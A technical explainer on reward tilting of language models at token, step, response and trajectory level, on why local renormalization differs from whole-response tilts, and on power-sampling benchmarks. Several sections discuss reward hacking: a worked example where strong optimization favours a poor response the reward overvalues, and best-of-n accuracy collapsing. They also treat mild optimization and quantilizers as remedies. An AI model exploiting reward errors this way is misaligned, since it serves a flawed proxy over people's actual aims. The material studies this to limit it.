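# Reward tilting by token, step, response or trajectory, and how mild optimization adds up over many steps

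## What is a reward tilt, and what can it be applied to?

A reward tilt changes a language model's probabilities to make high-reward outputs more likely while keeping the model close to its original behaviour. Much of the work on aligning language models aims at such a tilt, either by changing the model's weights with reinforcement learning or by choosing among the model's samples without changing the weights. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces the formula for the tilt to information theory of the 1960s and 1970s.

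### From next tokens to whole responses

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the prompt x and the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a complete response y = (y₁, …, y_T) is the product of these next-token probabilities:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

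If the three tokens of a short response have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.18. A response of several hundred tokens has a tiny probability even if every token was a likely choice, so people usually work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The model before any tilt is called the base model, written π_ref. It defines a probability distribution over whole texts, which we can reweight like any other.

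### The formula and the trade it makes

The reward r(y) is a number that scores a response. It may come from a program, such as a set of software tests, or from a reward model, usually a second language model that has learned from people's judgements of which answers are better. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the whole-response tilt is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the base model's average of exp(r/β), which makes the probabilities sum to one. The number β is the temperature of the tilt. When one response has a reward higher than another's by exactly β, the tilt multiplies the odds between them by e, about 2.7. A smaller β therefore means stronger optimization: near zero almost all probability goes to the response with the highest reward, and at very large values the base model hardly changes. (The notation varies. Some papers write λ for this temperature, and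 others use β for its inverse, so that a larger β there means a stronger tilt.)

The KL divergence, KL(π‖π_ref), is the standard measure of how far a distribution π has moved from the base model π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural.

The tilt is the best possible trade between reward and KL divergence. Suppose one wants the distribution with the highest value of

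(average reward under π) − β · KL(π‖π_ref).

*On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proves that the tilt is the only maximizer of average reward minus the KL penalty. Moving a little probability from one response to another changes the average reward in proportion to the difference between their rewards, and changes the penalty in proportion to β times the difference between their values of log(π/π_ref). Under the tilt, β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) equals r(y) minus a constant that is the same for all responses, so the two changes cancel for every pair and no shift of probability helps. Any other distribution falls short of the optimum by exactly β times its KL divergence from the tilt, so no distribution with the same KL divergence from the base model as the tilt gets a higher average reward.

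Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) showed in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the tilt raises the average reward by β times the sum of the KL divergences between the tilt and the base model in both directions. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the tilt as a Bayesian posterior, with the base model as the prior belief about texts and the reward as evidence.

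### Three responses, two temperatures

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example small enough to work through by hand, in which a prompt has three possible responses. A is good, B is mediocre, and C is poor and rare but has a feature that the reward overvalues. The first three columns below come from the example, and the tilts follow from the formula.

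| Response | True quality | Reward | Base model | Tilt, β = 0.1 | Tilt, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.771 | 0.310 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.038 | 0.690 |
| Average reward | | | 0.552 | 0.594 | 0.634 |
| Average true quality | | | 0.743 | 0.824 | 0.555 |
| KL divergence from base (nats) | | | 0 | 0.195 | 2.30 |

At β = 0.1, the factors exp(r/β) are about 493, 122 and 602. Multiplying them by the base probabilities gives 241, 59.5 and 12.0, and dividing each by their sum, 313, gives the tilted probabilities. Most of the probability that moves goes from B to A, which is desirable. The objective is 0.594 − 0.1 × 0.195 = 0.575, compared with 0.552 for the unchanged model. Always answering A would earn a higher reward, 0.62, but its divergence of 0.71 nats reduces the objective to 0.549, below that of the unchanged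 model. The result also agrees with the formula of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, since the divergences in the two directions are 0.195 and 0.228, and a tenth of their sum is the gain in reward, 0.042.

At β = 0.005, C's reward is still only 0.02 higher than A's, but that gap is now four times β, so the odds of C against A are multiplied by e⁴, or about 55. This more than makes up for C's rarity. C becomes 34.5 times as likely as it was under the base model, a factor called its density ratio. Of the three columns, this one has the highest average reward and the lowest average quality.

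### Why an imperfect reward makes people want mildness

The collapse at β = 0.005 is a case of reward hacking, in which optimization raises the score by exploiting errors in the reward. Nearly every reward in use is a proxy for what people want. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who overestimated the item's value most. Similarly, the highest-scoring response among many tends to be one that the proxy overrates.

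Experiments on reward tilting mostly use an approximation, because the exact tilt requires Z, an average over every possible response, which nobody can compute for texts of ordinary length. The simplest approximation, best-of-n, draws n responses from the base model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.2 nats for n = 512, a bound that Wahi (2026) takes from earlier work in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that on a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-n came close to the tilt's trade-off, closer than two common reinforcement learning methods did. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a softer version that picks among the n candidates at random with weights exp(r/β) and converges to the tilt as n grows.

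In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to n = 512 answers per question from a small Llama model and let a reward model choose among them. As n rose, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. A better reward model would presumably do better, and accuracy does not always decline. Wahi points out that a proxy with the same constant error on every response still ranks them all correctly and does no harm. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and similar methods, true quality has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, and it may rise throughout. The effect depends on whether the proxy's errors are among the responses it scores highest, which the person setting β or n usually does not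 know in advance.

This is why there is interest in mild optimization, which means improving on typical behaviour by a limited amount instead of seeking the maximum. The Alignment Forum's entry *soft optimizer* gives the example of an AI that is asked to paint one car pink, paints it, and stops. The argument for mildness is that the harder a system optimizes, the more stress it puts on every flaw in its goals and safeguards. Capping the goal does not make optimization mild, because an agent that gets the maximum score for one pink car may still go to extreme lengths to raise its probability of success from 0.999 to 0.9999.

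A tilt with a large β is mild in this sense, and so is best-of-n with a small n. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in 2015, sets an explicit limit. It samples at random from the top fraction q of a trusted distribution, ranked by reward, so no output can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, or ten times for the top tenth. In the three-response example, the top tenth is all of C (0.02) and part of A (0.08). The quantilizer gives C a fifth of the time, for an average quality of 0.80. Raising C's reward further would not change this, but it would make a tilt give C more often.

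### The four units

In the formula, y can be a piece of text, a complete response or something longer, because Zhang proves the result for any context and any set of outcomes that might follow it. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to find out why a program's calendar test fails and to repair it.

Token-level tilting treats the next token as the outcome. When the agent has written half a line of code that compares the year with some number, the tilt shifts probability between the tokens that could complete the line. It then renormalizes over the vocabulary and repeats the process for the next token. Wang and colleagues describe reward-augmented decoding, which uses a reward model in this way. Each renormalization takes little compute because the vocabulary is a finite list. Scoring is harder because half a line of code has not yet passed or failed any tests.

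In step-level tilting, the outcome is one step of reasoning, such as a short paragraph concluding that the fault must be in the treatment of leap years. The score usually comes from a process reward model, which is trained to score partial responses, typically after each reasoning step. An outcome reward model scores only the finished response. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) uses this distinction to organize the field. Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, apply step-level tilting to mathematics problems. A small model drafts several candidates for the next step, each ending at a blank line, and a process reward model scores them. The algorithm corrects each score for the difference between the small model and the large one it stands in for, then draws a candidate with a probability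 that grows exponentially with its corrected score. If the drawn candidate's corrected score is too low, the large model drafts the step instead. The algorithm then adds the chosen step to the text and repeats the procedure.

Whole-response tilting scores the complete message once, for instance by running the tests. Here the message is an explanation together with a proposed repair. This is the usual target of reinforcement learning from human feedback. As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the KL penalty is often applied to each token separately, while the reward is given at the end. The penalties along a response add up to log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for the whole response, so the training still targets a tilt of whole responses, even though its software can look token-level.

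An agent seldom finishes such a job in one message. It reads a file, runs the tests, gets an error, edits a function and runs the tests again. Trajectory tilting treats this whole run as the outcome. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) write a trajectory as an alternating sequence of observations, which the environment returns, and actions, which the model chooses, with one reward at the end. The model's probabilities cover only the actions, so Wahi requires the environment and the available actions to stay fixed in comparisons of ways to optimize an agent.

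### Two questions about local tilts

Each of these tilts is the best trade for its own unit, given its score. The trajectory contains the responses, which contain the steps and the tokens, but tilting every small unit does not generally reproduce the tilt of the whole. In *PoEM*, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) build a decoder that renormalizes at every token, and they note that its distribution generally differs from their whole-sequence target. A token-by-token rule that reproduced the whole would need the lookahead value of each partial response, which is the base model's average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the response could continue. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) treats this value as the ideal score for partial reasoning, and Khalaf and colleagues note that the number of continuations it covers grows exponentially with the remaining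 length. How far from the tilt of the whole do practical methods end up when they use scores that are easier to compute?

The other question is whether choices that are mild one at a time stay mild in total, since KL divergence accumulates over steps. Zhu and colleagues compared an agent before and after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. Under the base model, the trained agent's single actions looked almost ordinary, with an average negative log-probability of 12.20, against 10.25 for the base model's own actions. Over a whole successful run, the log of the density ratio reached about 228, against 26 for successful runs of the base model. A log ratio of 228 means that the trained agent was about 10⁹⁹ times more likely than the base model to produce that run. The ratio includes the agent's reasoning while the single-action figure does not, and the training was not designed to be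 mild. Still, the gap is reason to doubt that we can infer much about a whole run from a limit on each step.

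## Why does tilting every token not tilt the whole response?

A token-level tilt sets each token's probability from a score for the text so far. The whole-response tilt also implies a probability for each next token, but that probability depends on everything that could follow. Local methods differ from the whole-response tilt because they ignore some of these possible continuations or estimate their effect badly.

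### The exact next-token rule

Write y_{≤t} for the first t tokens of a response and y_{<t} for the tokens before the t-th. Under the whole-response tilt, the probability of a beginning is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that start with it, each of which is π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. The base probability of the beginning is a factor in every term of the sum. What remains is an average over the base model's completions, so

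π*(y_{≤t}) = π_ref(y_{≤t}) · V(y_{≤t}) / Z,

where V(y_{≤t}) is the lookahead value, the base model's average of exp(r/β) over all completions of y_{≤t}. For an empty text V equals Z, and for a finished response it is simply exp(r/β). Dividing this formula by the same formula for one token fewer gives the exact next-token rule:

π*(y_t | y_{<t}) = π_ref(y_t | y_{<t}) · V(y_{≤t}) / V(y_{<t}).

These probabilities sum to one because V(y_{<t}) is the base model's average of V over the possible next tokens. If we multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, every V cancels except the first and the last, which leaves π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, the original tilt. Zhang derives the rule from the ratio of the probabilities of successive beginnings. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) states it for "actions" that can be single tokens or longer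 chunks, so it holds for reasoning steps too.

Knowing V would let one sample efficiently from the whole-response tilt. Without it, one can draw complete responses and accept each with a probability proportional to exp(r/β), but the expected number of attempts grows with the largest density ratio that any response has under the tilt. With V, one can accept or reject each token as it is drawn, and the computation grows only with the response length times the largest ratio for a single token. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that the ratio for a whole response of H tokens can reach 2^H even when no single token becomes more than twice as likely. Computing V is usually intractable too, so practical methods use a substitute.

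### Why the average reward is the wrong score

The average reward of the base model's completions is not an adequate substitute, as a small example shows. Let β = 0.5, and let the base model be equally likely to begin with token a or token b. After a, the response earns a reward of 2 with probability 0.1 and otherwise 0. After b, it always earns 0.5.

The average reward is 0.2 after a and 0.5 after b. Tilting by the average reward gives the two tokens weights of exp(0.2/0.5) = 1.49 and exp(0.5/0.5) = 2.72, so token a comes first 35% of the time. The lookahead values are V(a) = 0.1 · e⁴ + 0.9 = 6.36 and V(b) = e = 2.72, so token a comes first 70% of the time under the whole-response tilt. The table shows the results of applying each rule through the end of the response, assuming that the token after a determines the reward.

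| | Base model | Average-reward tilt at each token | Whole-response tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begins with a | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Earns reward 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Average reward | 0.35 | 0.93 | 1.35 |
| KL divergence from base (nats) | 0 | 0.60 | 1.19 |
| Average reward − β · KL | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

The two rules differ only at the first token. Once the response has begun with a, both raise the chance of the high reward from 10% to 86%. The score of 0.2 for a would be right if that chance stayed at 10%, that is, if the tilting stopped after one token. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) solves this one-token problem. Its value function is the expected reward when the base model completes the text, and its objective penalizes only the KL divergence of the next token. Tilting by expected reward is the unique optimum for that objective, but a decoder that tilts every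 token violates the assumption that the base model completes the text.

The lookahead value takes the later tilting into account, although it is an average over untilted completions. On the scale of the reward, it becomes β · log V. Rohatgi and colleagues identify this with the regularized value function of reinforcement learning, which is the highest average reward, minus the KL penalty, that any continuation can achieve. For a, this value is 0.925, because the tilted continuation has an average reward of 1.72 and a KL penalty of 0.79. The value can also be used to divide the credit for a response among its tokens. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) gives the standard result that the log density ratio of each token under the optimal policy is the token's change in this value, divided by β. Choosing a contributes 0.34 and the token that secures the reward contributes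 2.15. They add up to 2.49, which is r/β − log Z for the whole response.

In this example, a smaller β makes the average-reward rule earn even less. At β = 0.25 its average reward drops from 0.93 to 0.85, and it approaches 0.5 as β goes to zero, since the response then always begins with b. The whole-response tilt's average reward rises to 1.96 at β = 0.25 and approaches 2. The two rules become more alike as β grows, because for a mild tilt β · log V is roughly the average reward plus the variance of the reward divided by 2β, and the second term shrinks. At β = 1, 50% of responses begin with a under the whole-response tilt, compared with 43% under the average-reward rule.

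The exact rule is not necessarily safer. Its extra weight on a comes entirely from a rare, very high reward, which could be a reward model error. If the reward of 2 is such an error, the exact tilt produces the faulty response twice as often as the average-reward rule does.

Rare outcomes also make V hard to estimate. The tenth of completions that succeed contribute 5.46 of the 6.36 in V(a). If one samples ten completions of a, there is a 35% chance that none succeeds, in which case the estimate of V(a) is 1 and a gets a probability of 27%. Rohatgi and colleagues describe the usual remedy of training a model to predict exp(r/β) from partial responses by regression on many sampled completions. Such a model is specific to the base model that produced the completions and to one value of β, so changing the strength of the tilt requires retraining.

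### What renormalizing at every token leaves out

The same comparison can be made for any score, not only the average reward. Let s be a score for partial responses that starts at 0 for the empty text and equals the reward r once the response is finished. A token-level tilt multiplies each token's base probability by the exponential of the gain in score, divided by β, and renormalizes:

π_tok(y_t | y_{<t}) = π_ref(y_t | y_{<t}) · exp([s(y_{≤t}) − s(y_{<t})]/β) / Z_t.

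The local normalizer Z_t is the base model's average of the exponential factor over the possible next tokens, and it depends on the text so far. (Using s(y_{≤t}) instead of the gain would give the same probabilities, because s(y_{<t}) is the same for every candidate token.) Along a complete response the gains add up to r(y). The product of the token probabilities is therefore π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) divided by all the local normalizers, whereas the whole-response tilt divides the same quantity by the single constant Z. Hence

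π*(y) = π_tok(y) · (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T) / Z.

Hamidieh and colleagues state this identity for PoEM, their method for predicting the outcome of reinforcement learning on a new reward by combining models already trained on other rewards. PoEM's token scores are weighted sums of those models' log-probability ratios to the base model, and they add up over a response as the identity requires. Because the identity is exact, responses from the token-level decoder can be corrected to represent the whole-response target by weighting each one by the product of its local normalizers. Sequential Monte Carlo uses weights of this kind while the responses are still being generated.

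A large Z_t means that the base model has many ways to gain score, or one way to gain a lot, from that point in the text. The whole-response tilt gives more probability to beginnings that lead to such points. Token-level tilting divides by Z_t at those points, which removes that advantage. In the example above, with the average reward as the score, the second normalizer is 4.26 after a and 1 after b. The average-reward rule gives odds of 0.55 to 1 in favour of a. Multiplying them by 4.26 gives 2.34 to 1, or the 70% probability that a has under the whole-response tilt.

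The product of the normalizers can differ greatly between long responses. If the normalizers along one response are 1% larger than along another at each of 500 tokens, the token-level rule gets the odds between the two wrong by a factor of 1.01⁵⁰⁰, about 145. But differences in opposite directions at different tokens cancel, so we can't infer the size of the error from length alone.

The identity also explains what is special about the lookahead value. If the score is β · log V, renormalization removes nothing, because V of the text so far is the average of V over the next tokens, which makes every local normalizer equal 1. The score for the empty text is then β · log Z, which takes the place of the constant.

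### Reward models trained on partial responses

The score often comes from a reward model trained on people's preferences between pairs of responses. The usual training objective, the Bradley–Terry loss, fits the scores so that the difference between two responses' scores gives the log-odds that people prefer the first. *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a decoder uses such a model at every token.

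They first prove that a reward model trained only on complete responses may assign any scores to partial ones, because the loss fixes only the total for a finished response. In the extreme case, the score stays at zero until the last token and then jumps to its final value. This model fits the training data perfectly, but a decoder that follows it samples every token before the last from the untilted base model. A small test suggests that the problem occurs in practice. Two people compared pairs of summaries, some of them cut off early, and picked the more promising one. A full-response reward model agreed with them on 80% of the complete pairs, but on only 43% to 50% of the pairs cut off a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The individual percentages are rough because there were only 40 pairs in all, but agreement on the partial summaries was no better than chance.

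Rashid and colleagues therefore train the reward model on partial responses too, giving each the label, preferred or not, of the full response it came from. With unlimited data, the difference between the scores of two partial responses is then the log-odds that the first leads to the preferred response. Decoding with this model produced better-scoring summaries than earlier token-level methods did, but it still does not produce the whole-response tilt.

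Their theorem says what it produces instead. For each length i, one can define a separate tilt of the first i tokens, using the reward model's score for those tokens as the reward. Call it π_i. The decoder's probability for the i-th token is proportional to

π_i(y_{≤i}) / π_{i−1}(y_{<i}).

The numerator and denominator come from different distributions, π_i and π_{i−1}, so this is not the ordinary formula for a conditional probability. Summing π_i over its last token gives a distribution over the first i − 1 tokens that generally differs from π_{i−1}, because the tilt for length i − 1 uses a score that doesn't account for what the i-th token might add. The decoder uses a new target distribution at every token, and only the last one is the tilt of the complete response.

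The example with a and b shows that the difference can matter even with perfect training. Suppose people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model with the stated rewards, and the training responses come from the base model. A response that begins with a then beats one that begins with b with probability 0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.38 = 0.42. The learned score of a is therefore 0.32 lower than that of b, and at β = 0.5 the decoder begins with a 35% of the time, about the same as under the average-reward rule. A preference records which response won but gives little information about the margin, while V depends heavily on the size of rare successes. The learned scores also do not depend on β, whereas β · log V does.

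Rashid and colleagues accept this to keep the method tractable, and add that none of the tilts for different lengths is necessarily better than the others. The second claim is hard to accept if the reward is meant for finished responses, because then only the full-length tilt makes the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence, and the others matter only as steps towards it.

### Sharpening a model without a reward

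Tilting every token can fail to tilt the whole response even when every score is known exactly, so the difficulty is not just in learning to score unfinished text.

The power distribution raises the base model's probability for each complete response to a power α greater than 1, then renormalizes once. This shifts probability toward responses that were already likely. It is a whole-response tilt with reward log π_ref(y) and β = 1/(α − 1). Low-temperature sampling, the token-level counterpart, raises each next-token probability to the power α and renormalizes at every token. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that the two are different and call the belief that they are the same a common misconception.

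Their Proposition 1 compares the weights that the two methods give to a candidate token. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete response to the power α, then adds up the results for the responses that contain the token. Low-temperature sampling adds up the probabilities first, since a next-token probability is already a sum over futures, and then raises the total to the power α. When α is greater than 1, the power distribution therefore favors a token that has one very likely future, while low-temperature sampling favors a token whose futures have a high total probability, even if no single future is likely.

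Karan and Du illustrate this with responses of two tokens. Rescaled to sum to one, their probabilities are 0.44 for ab, 0.28 for ba, 0.28 for bb and zero for aa. Let α = 2. In the power distribution, the first token a has weight 0.44² = 0.194 and b has weight 0.28² + 0.28² = 0.157, so the response begins with a 55% of the time. In low-temperature sampling, a has the same weight but b has weight (0.28 + 0.28)² = 0.314, so the response begins with a 38% of the time.

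| Response | Base model | Low-temperature sampling | Power distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| ba | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
| bb | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

Low-temperature sampling makes the most likely response, ab, less likely than it was under the base model. The distribution over responses has become flatter, even though the low temperature sharpens every token choice.

An appendix generalizes the example. Suppose one token has total probability ε, all of it on a single future, and another has a larger total ε′, spread evenly over N futures. The power distribution gives more weight to the first token whenever ε is greater than ε′ / N^{1−1/α}, while low-temperature sampling always gives more to the second. The value of α that worked best in the paper's experiments was 4. With that value and N = 100, the first token can be up to about 30 times less likely than the second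 and still get more weight under the power distribution.

Karan and Du see this as a built-in form of planning, because it steers away from tokens that look good but lead only to improbable continuations. They note that such tokens are associated with failures of reasoning. But the formula treats each wording as a separate continuation, so a hundred wordings of one correct argument lower a token's weight just as much as a hundred different errors do. Whether sharpening whole responses improves answers therefore has to be tested, and in their tests on mathematics, code and science questions it did better than low-temperature sampling.

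A sampler for the power distribution can start from an ordinary response, pick a random position, regenerate everything after it, and accept the new version with a probability that depends on how the two versions compare under the power distribution. It repeats these steps many times as the response grows block by block. By one estimate, this takes nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary generation.

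Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, looked for a cheaper way and isolated the difference between the two methods in a single factor. Their Theorem 3.1 states that the power distribution's probability for the next token x_t is proportional to

p(x_t | text so far)^α · ζ_t(x_t),

where p is the base model and ζ_t(x_t) is the sum, over all continuations after x_t, of the continuation's probability raised to the power α. Without ζ_t, this is low-temperature sampling. The factor is the part of the lookahead value that concerns the future. It can also be written as the base model's average of p^{α−1} over continuations, so one can estimate it by sampling. In the two-token example, ζ is 1 for a, whose continuation is certain, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for b. Multiplying the low-temperature weights by these factors gives 0.194 and 0.157, as before.

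The algorithm of Ji and colleagues takes the few most likely candidates for the next token, generates M continuations of each, estimates ζ_t from them, and draws a token with the corrected weights. Each estimate of ζ_t is right on average, but the probabilities are ratios of these estimates, so they have a bias that shrinks in proportion to 1/M. The algorithm reduces this bias by recomputing the probabilities with each continuation left out in turn and combining the results, which makes the bias shrink in proportion to 1/M² instead. It can also save more computation by cutting the continuations off after a fixed number of tokens, but the estimate then leaves out everything after the cutoff.

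*The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature* (2026) reaches the same structure from a different problem. The correct token score is again a multiple of the token's log-probability plus a term for the remaining text, so the log-probability alone is not enough.

### When local and global tilts agree

No tokens follow the last one, so its lookahead value is exp(r/β) itself, and a token-level tilt that uses the true reward gives the exact probabilities. Ji and colleagues note that the same happens with sharpening, where ζ_t is 1 at the last token and low-temperature sampling coincides with the power distribution. Both results take the preceding text as given, and those earlier tokens may still have been sampled with the wrong probabilities.

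The identity for local normalizers implies that the two distributions over whole responses are equal when the product of the normalizers is the same for every response. Hamidieh and colleagues mention the simplest case, in which the normalizers do not depend on the text so far. This happens when the reward is a sum of separate scores for the tokens and the base model chooses each token independently of the others.

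Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a response consists of H random bits, the reward is the fraction of ones, and β = 1/H. The lookahead value after h bits is

V = ((1 + e)/2)^{H−h} · exp(number of ones so far).

The first factor stands for the future, and it is the same for every beginning of length h, so it cancels when we compare the two possible next bits. Each bit is a one with probability e/(1 + e), or 73%, whether we tilt bit by bit or all at once. (The small β offsets the division of the reward by H, so the tilt of each bit does not weaken as responses get longer.)

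Even when a reward is a sum over tokens, tilting each token can differ from tilting the whole response if the tokens aren't independent. The log-probability of a response is such a sum, but the two ways of sharpening gave different results because the first token changed how predictable the second was. A reward for using short words probably comes close to meeting both conditions, additivity and independence, since using one short word has little effect on the chance of using more later. A reward for code that passes its tests meets neither, because the tests score the program as a whole and an early choice of algorithm can decide whether any likely continuation will pass.

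## How much does the difference matter in measured systems?

In theory, the gap between tilting each token and tilting the whole response can be anything from zero to enormous, so its practical size has to be measured. Most measurements are of sharpening, which uses the base model's own log-probability as the score. Because sharpening needs no learned reward model, any gap comes either from where the two methods normalize or from imperfect sampling of the whole-sequence target.

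### Reasoning benchmarks

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, sharpened four small open models with α = 4. The token-level rule was low-temperature sampling. Three other methods approximated the power distribution. Karan and Du's sampler repeatedly regenerates the end of a draft, Ji and colleagues' method uses look-ahead, and Power-SMC, a form of sequential Monte Carlo, extends 64 candidates in parallel. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-7B solved in one attempt. MATH500 contains competition mathematics, GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and HumanEval contains short programming tasks. The last column is the token-level rule's gain divided by the whole-sequence samplers' gain.

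| Task | Ordinary sampling | Token-level low temperature | Whole-sequence samplers | Share of gain captured locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6–71.5 | 60–63% |
| GSM8K | 60.7 | 77.0 | 82.5–84.8 | 68–75% |
| GPQA | 21.7 | 29.3 | 31.8–33.3 | 66–75% |
| HumanEval | 64.0 | 72.0 | 75.6–78.1 | 57–69% |

On MATH500, the local rule gains 13.0 points and the whole-sequence samplers gain 20.8 to 21.7. Across all 16 combinations of model and task, the local rule's median gain is 60% of Power-SMC's, but this share varies widely. For Phi-3.5-mini, it is 96% on HumanEval and 20% on GPQA. For Qwen3-4B, a model tuned for long reasoning, low temperature did worse than ordinary sampling on two of the four tasks, including HumanEval, where it scored 40.8% against 46.8%.

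Azizi and colleagues suggest that strong sharpening from the first token makes Qwen3-4B end its reasoning too early. Power-SMC raises α gradually over the first 100 tokens, and it did better than ordinary sampling on all four tasks. The sampler of Karan and Du has the same final target but doesn't raise α gradually, and it scored 45.7% on HumanEval, also slightly below ordinary sampling. So some of Power-SMC's advantage on this model probably comes from how it approximates the target.

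The extra accuracy usually takes more time. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, low temperature took 1.24 times as long as ordinary sampling, Power-SMC 1.61 times, and Karan and Du's sampler 28.3 times. Ji and colleagues reported 2.5 to 3.5 times for their method. Across all the models and tasks, Power-SMC took 0.8 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling, and Karan and Du's sampler took 10 to 43 times as long. These are waiting times, and Power-SMC uses far more computation than one would infer from them because it generates 64 candidates in parallel.

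A fairer test gives the local rule the same token budget. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling: Cutting at Decision Points*, improved Karan and Du's sampler by regenerating drafts from points where the model's uncertainty jumps. They compared it with low-temperature best-of-n, drawing responses until they matched the sampler's token count and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability. The whole-sequence sampler scored higher in five of six comparisons, on two models and three tasks, so its advantage does not come only from using more tokens.

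Their main experiments also show how much the local rule's share of the gain depends on the baseline. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500, ordinary sampling solved 35.9% of problems, low temperature 62.3%, and their sampler 71.9%. Low temperature, the local rule, thus captured 73% of the gain, compared with 60% in the Power-SMC experiment, mainly because ordinary sampling started 14 points lower here. The remaining gaps were similar, at 9.6 points here and 8.7 in the Power-SMC experiment. The gap was smaller for some other models, and just 2.4 points for Phi-4-mini. On Qwen2.5-7B, Karan and Du's original sampler reached 67.4%, 4.5 points below the newer one, so the choice of sampler for the same target can matter about half as much as the choice between a local and a global target.

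On GPQA the gap nearly disappeared. Qwen2.5-7B answered 29.4% of questions correctly with ordinary sampling, 29.5% at low temperature and 30.2% with the best whole-sequence sampler. The other three whole-sequence samplers did slightly worse than low temperature. The larger gains that Azizi and colleagues found on GPQA may partly reflect formatting. They count a response as wrong unless it contains an exact option letter, and their 21.7% for ordinary sampling is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

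### Earlier studies of open-ended text

Before the work on power sampling, researchers asked the same question about methods that exclude unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely next tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose total probability reaches a threshold. Both normally renormalize the remaining probabilities at every token. The global version removes every complete text that contains an excluded token and renormalizes once. This is a whole-response tilt with a reward of zero for permitted texts and minus infinity for all others.

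Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation*, compared the two versions on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They scored the results with MAUVE, an automatic measure of similarity to human text (higher is better). The global version scored worse in most settings, often by a lot. It scored 0.06 against the local version's 0.38 with the largest model and k = 100, and 0.11 against 0.51 with nucleus sampling at a threshold of 0.9.

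Gareev and colleagues give three reasons. First, global decoding produces shorter texts, because each added token multiplies a text's probability by a number below one, and local renormalization partly offsets this. Second, the texts to which a model assigns the highest probability are often not the best ones. Third, when a model falls into a repetitive loop, nearly all its probability is on permitted tokens, so local renormalization hardly raises the loop's probability. It does raise the probability of more varied text, which global decoding does not. They conclude that the distortion may be useful.

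Kempton and Burrell (2025) reached the opposite view in *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies*. They point out that the texts in the earlier study differed in length by up to a factor of four, and that the study compared the two versions at the same k even though they differ in diversity. When they fixed the length at 15 tokens and compared versions with equal entropy, a measure of diversity, the global versions of top-k and nucleus sampling produced text with a higher log-probability. However, the paper also proves that global normalization is optimal for this trade-off between entropy and log-probability, so the experiment shows that the effect is visible in practice, but not that people would prefer the text.

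They also measured the distortion directly, without relying on any notion of quality. They generated 1,000 pairs of 100-token texts with Llama 2-7B and calculated how far local normalization changed the odds between the two texts in each pair. At a temperature of 0.86, the median change was a factor of 392, and in a tenth of the pairs it was more than six million. For nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.95, the median was only 1.4. A temperature of 0.86 corresponds to α = 1.16, much milder than the α = 4 used in the reasoning experiments. However, the distortion is smaller when the next token is more predictable, and mathematical derivations are usually more predictable than free text that starts from the single word "The".

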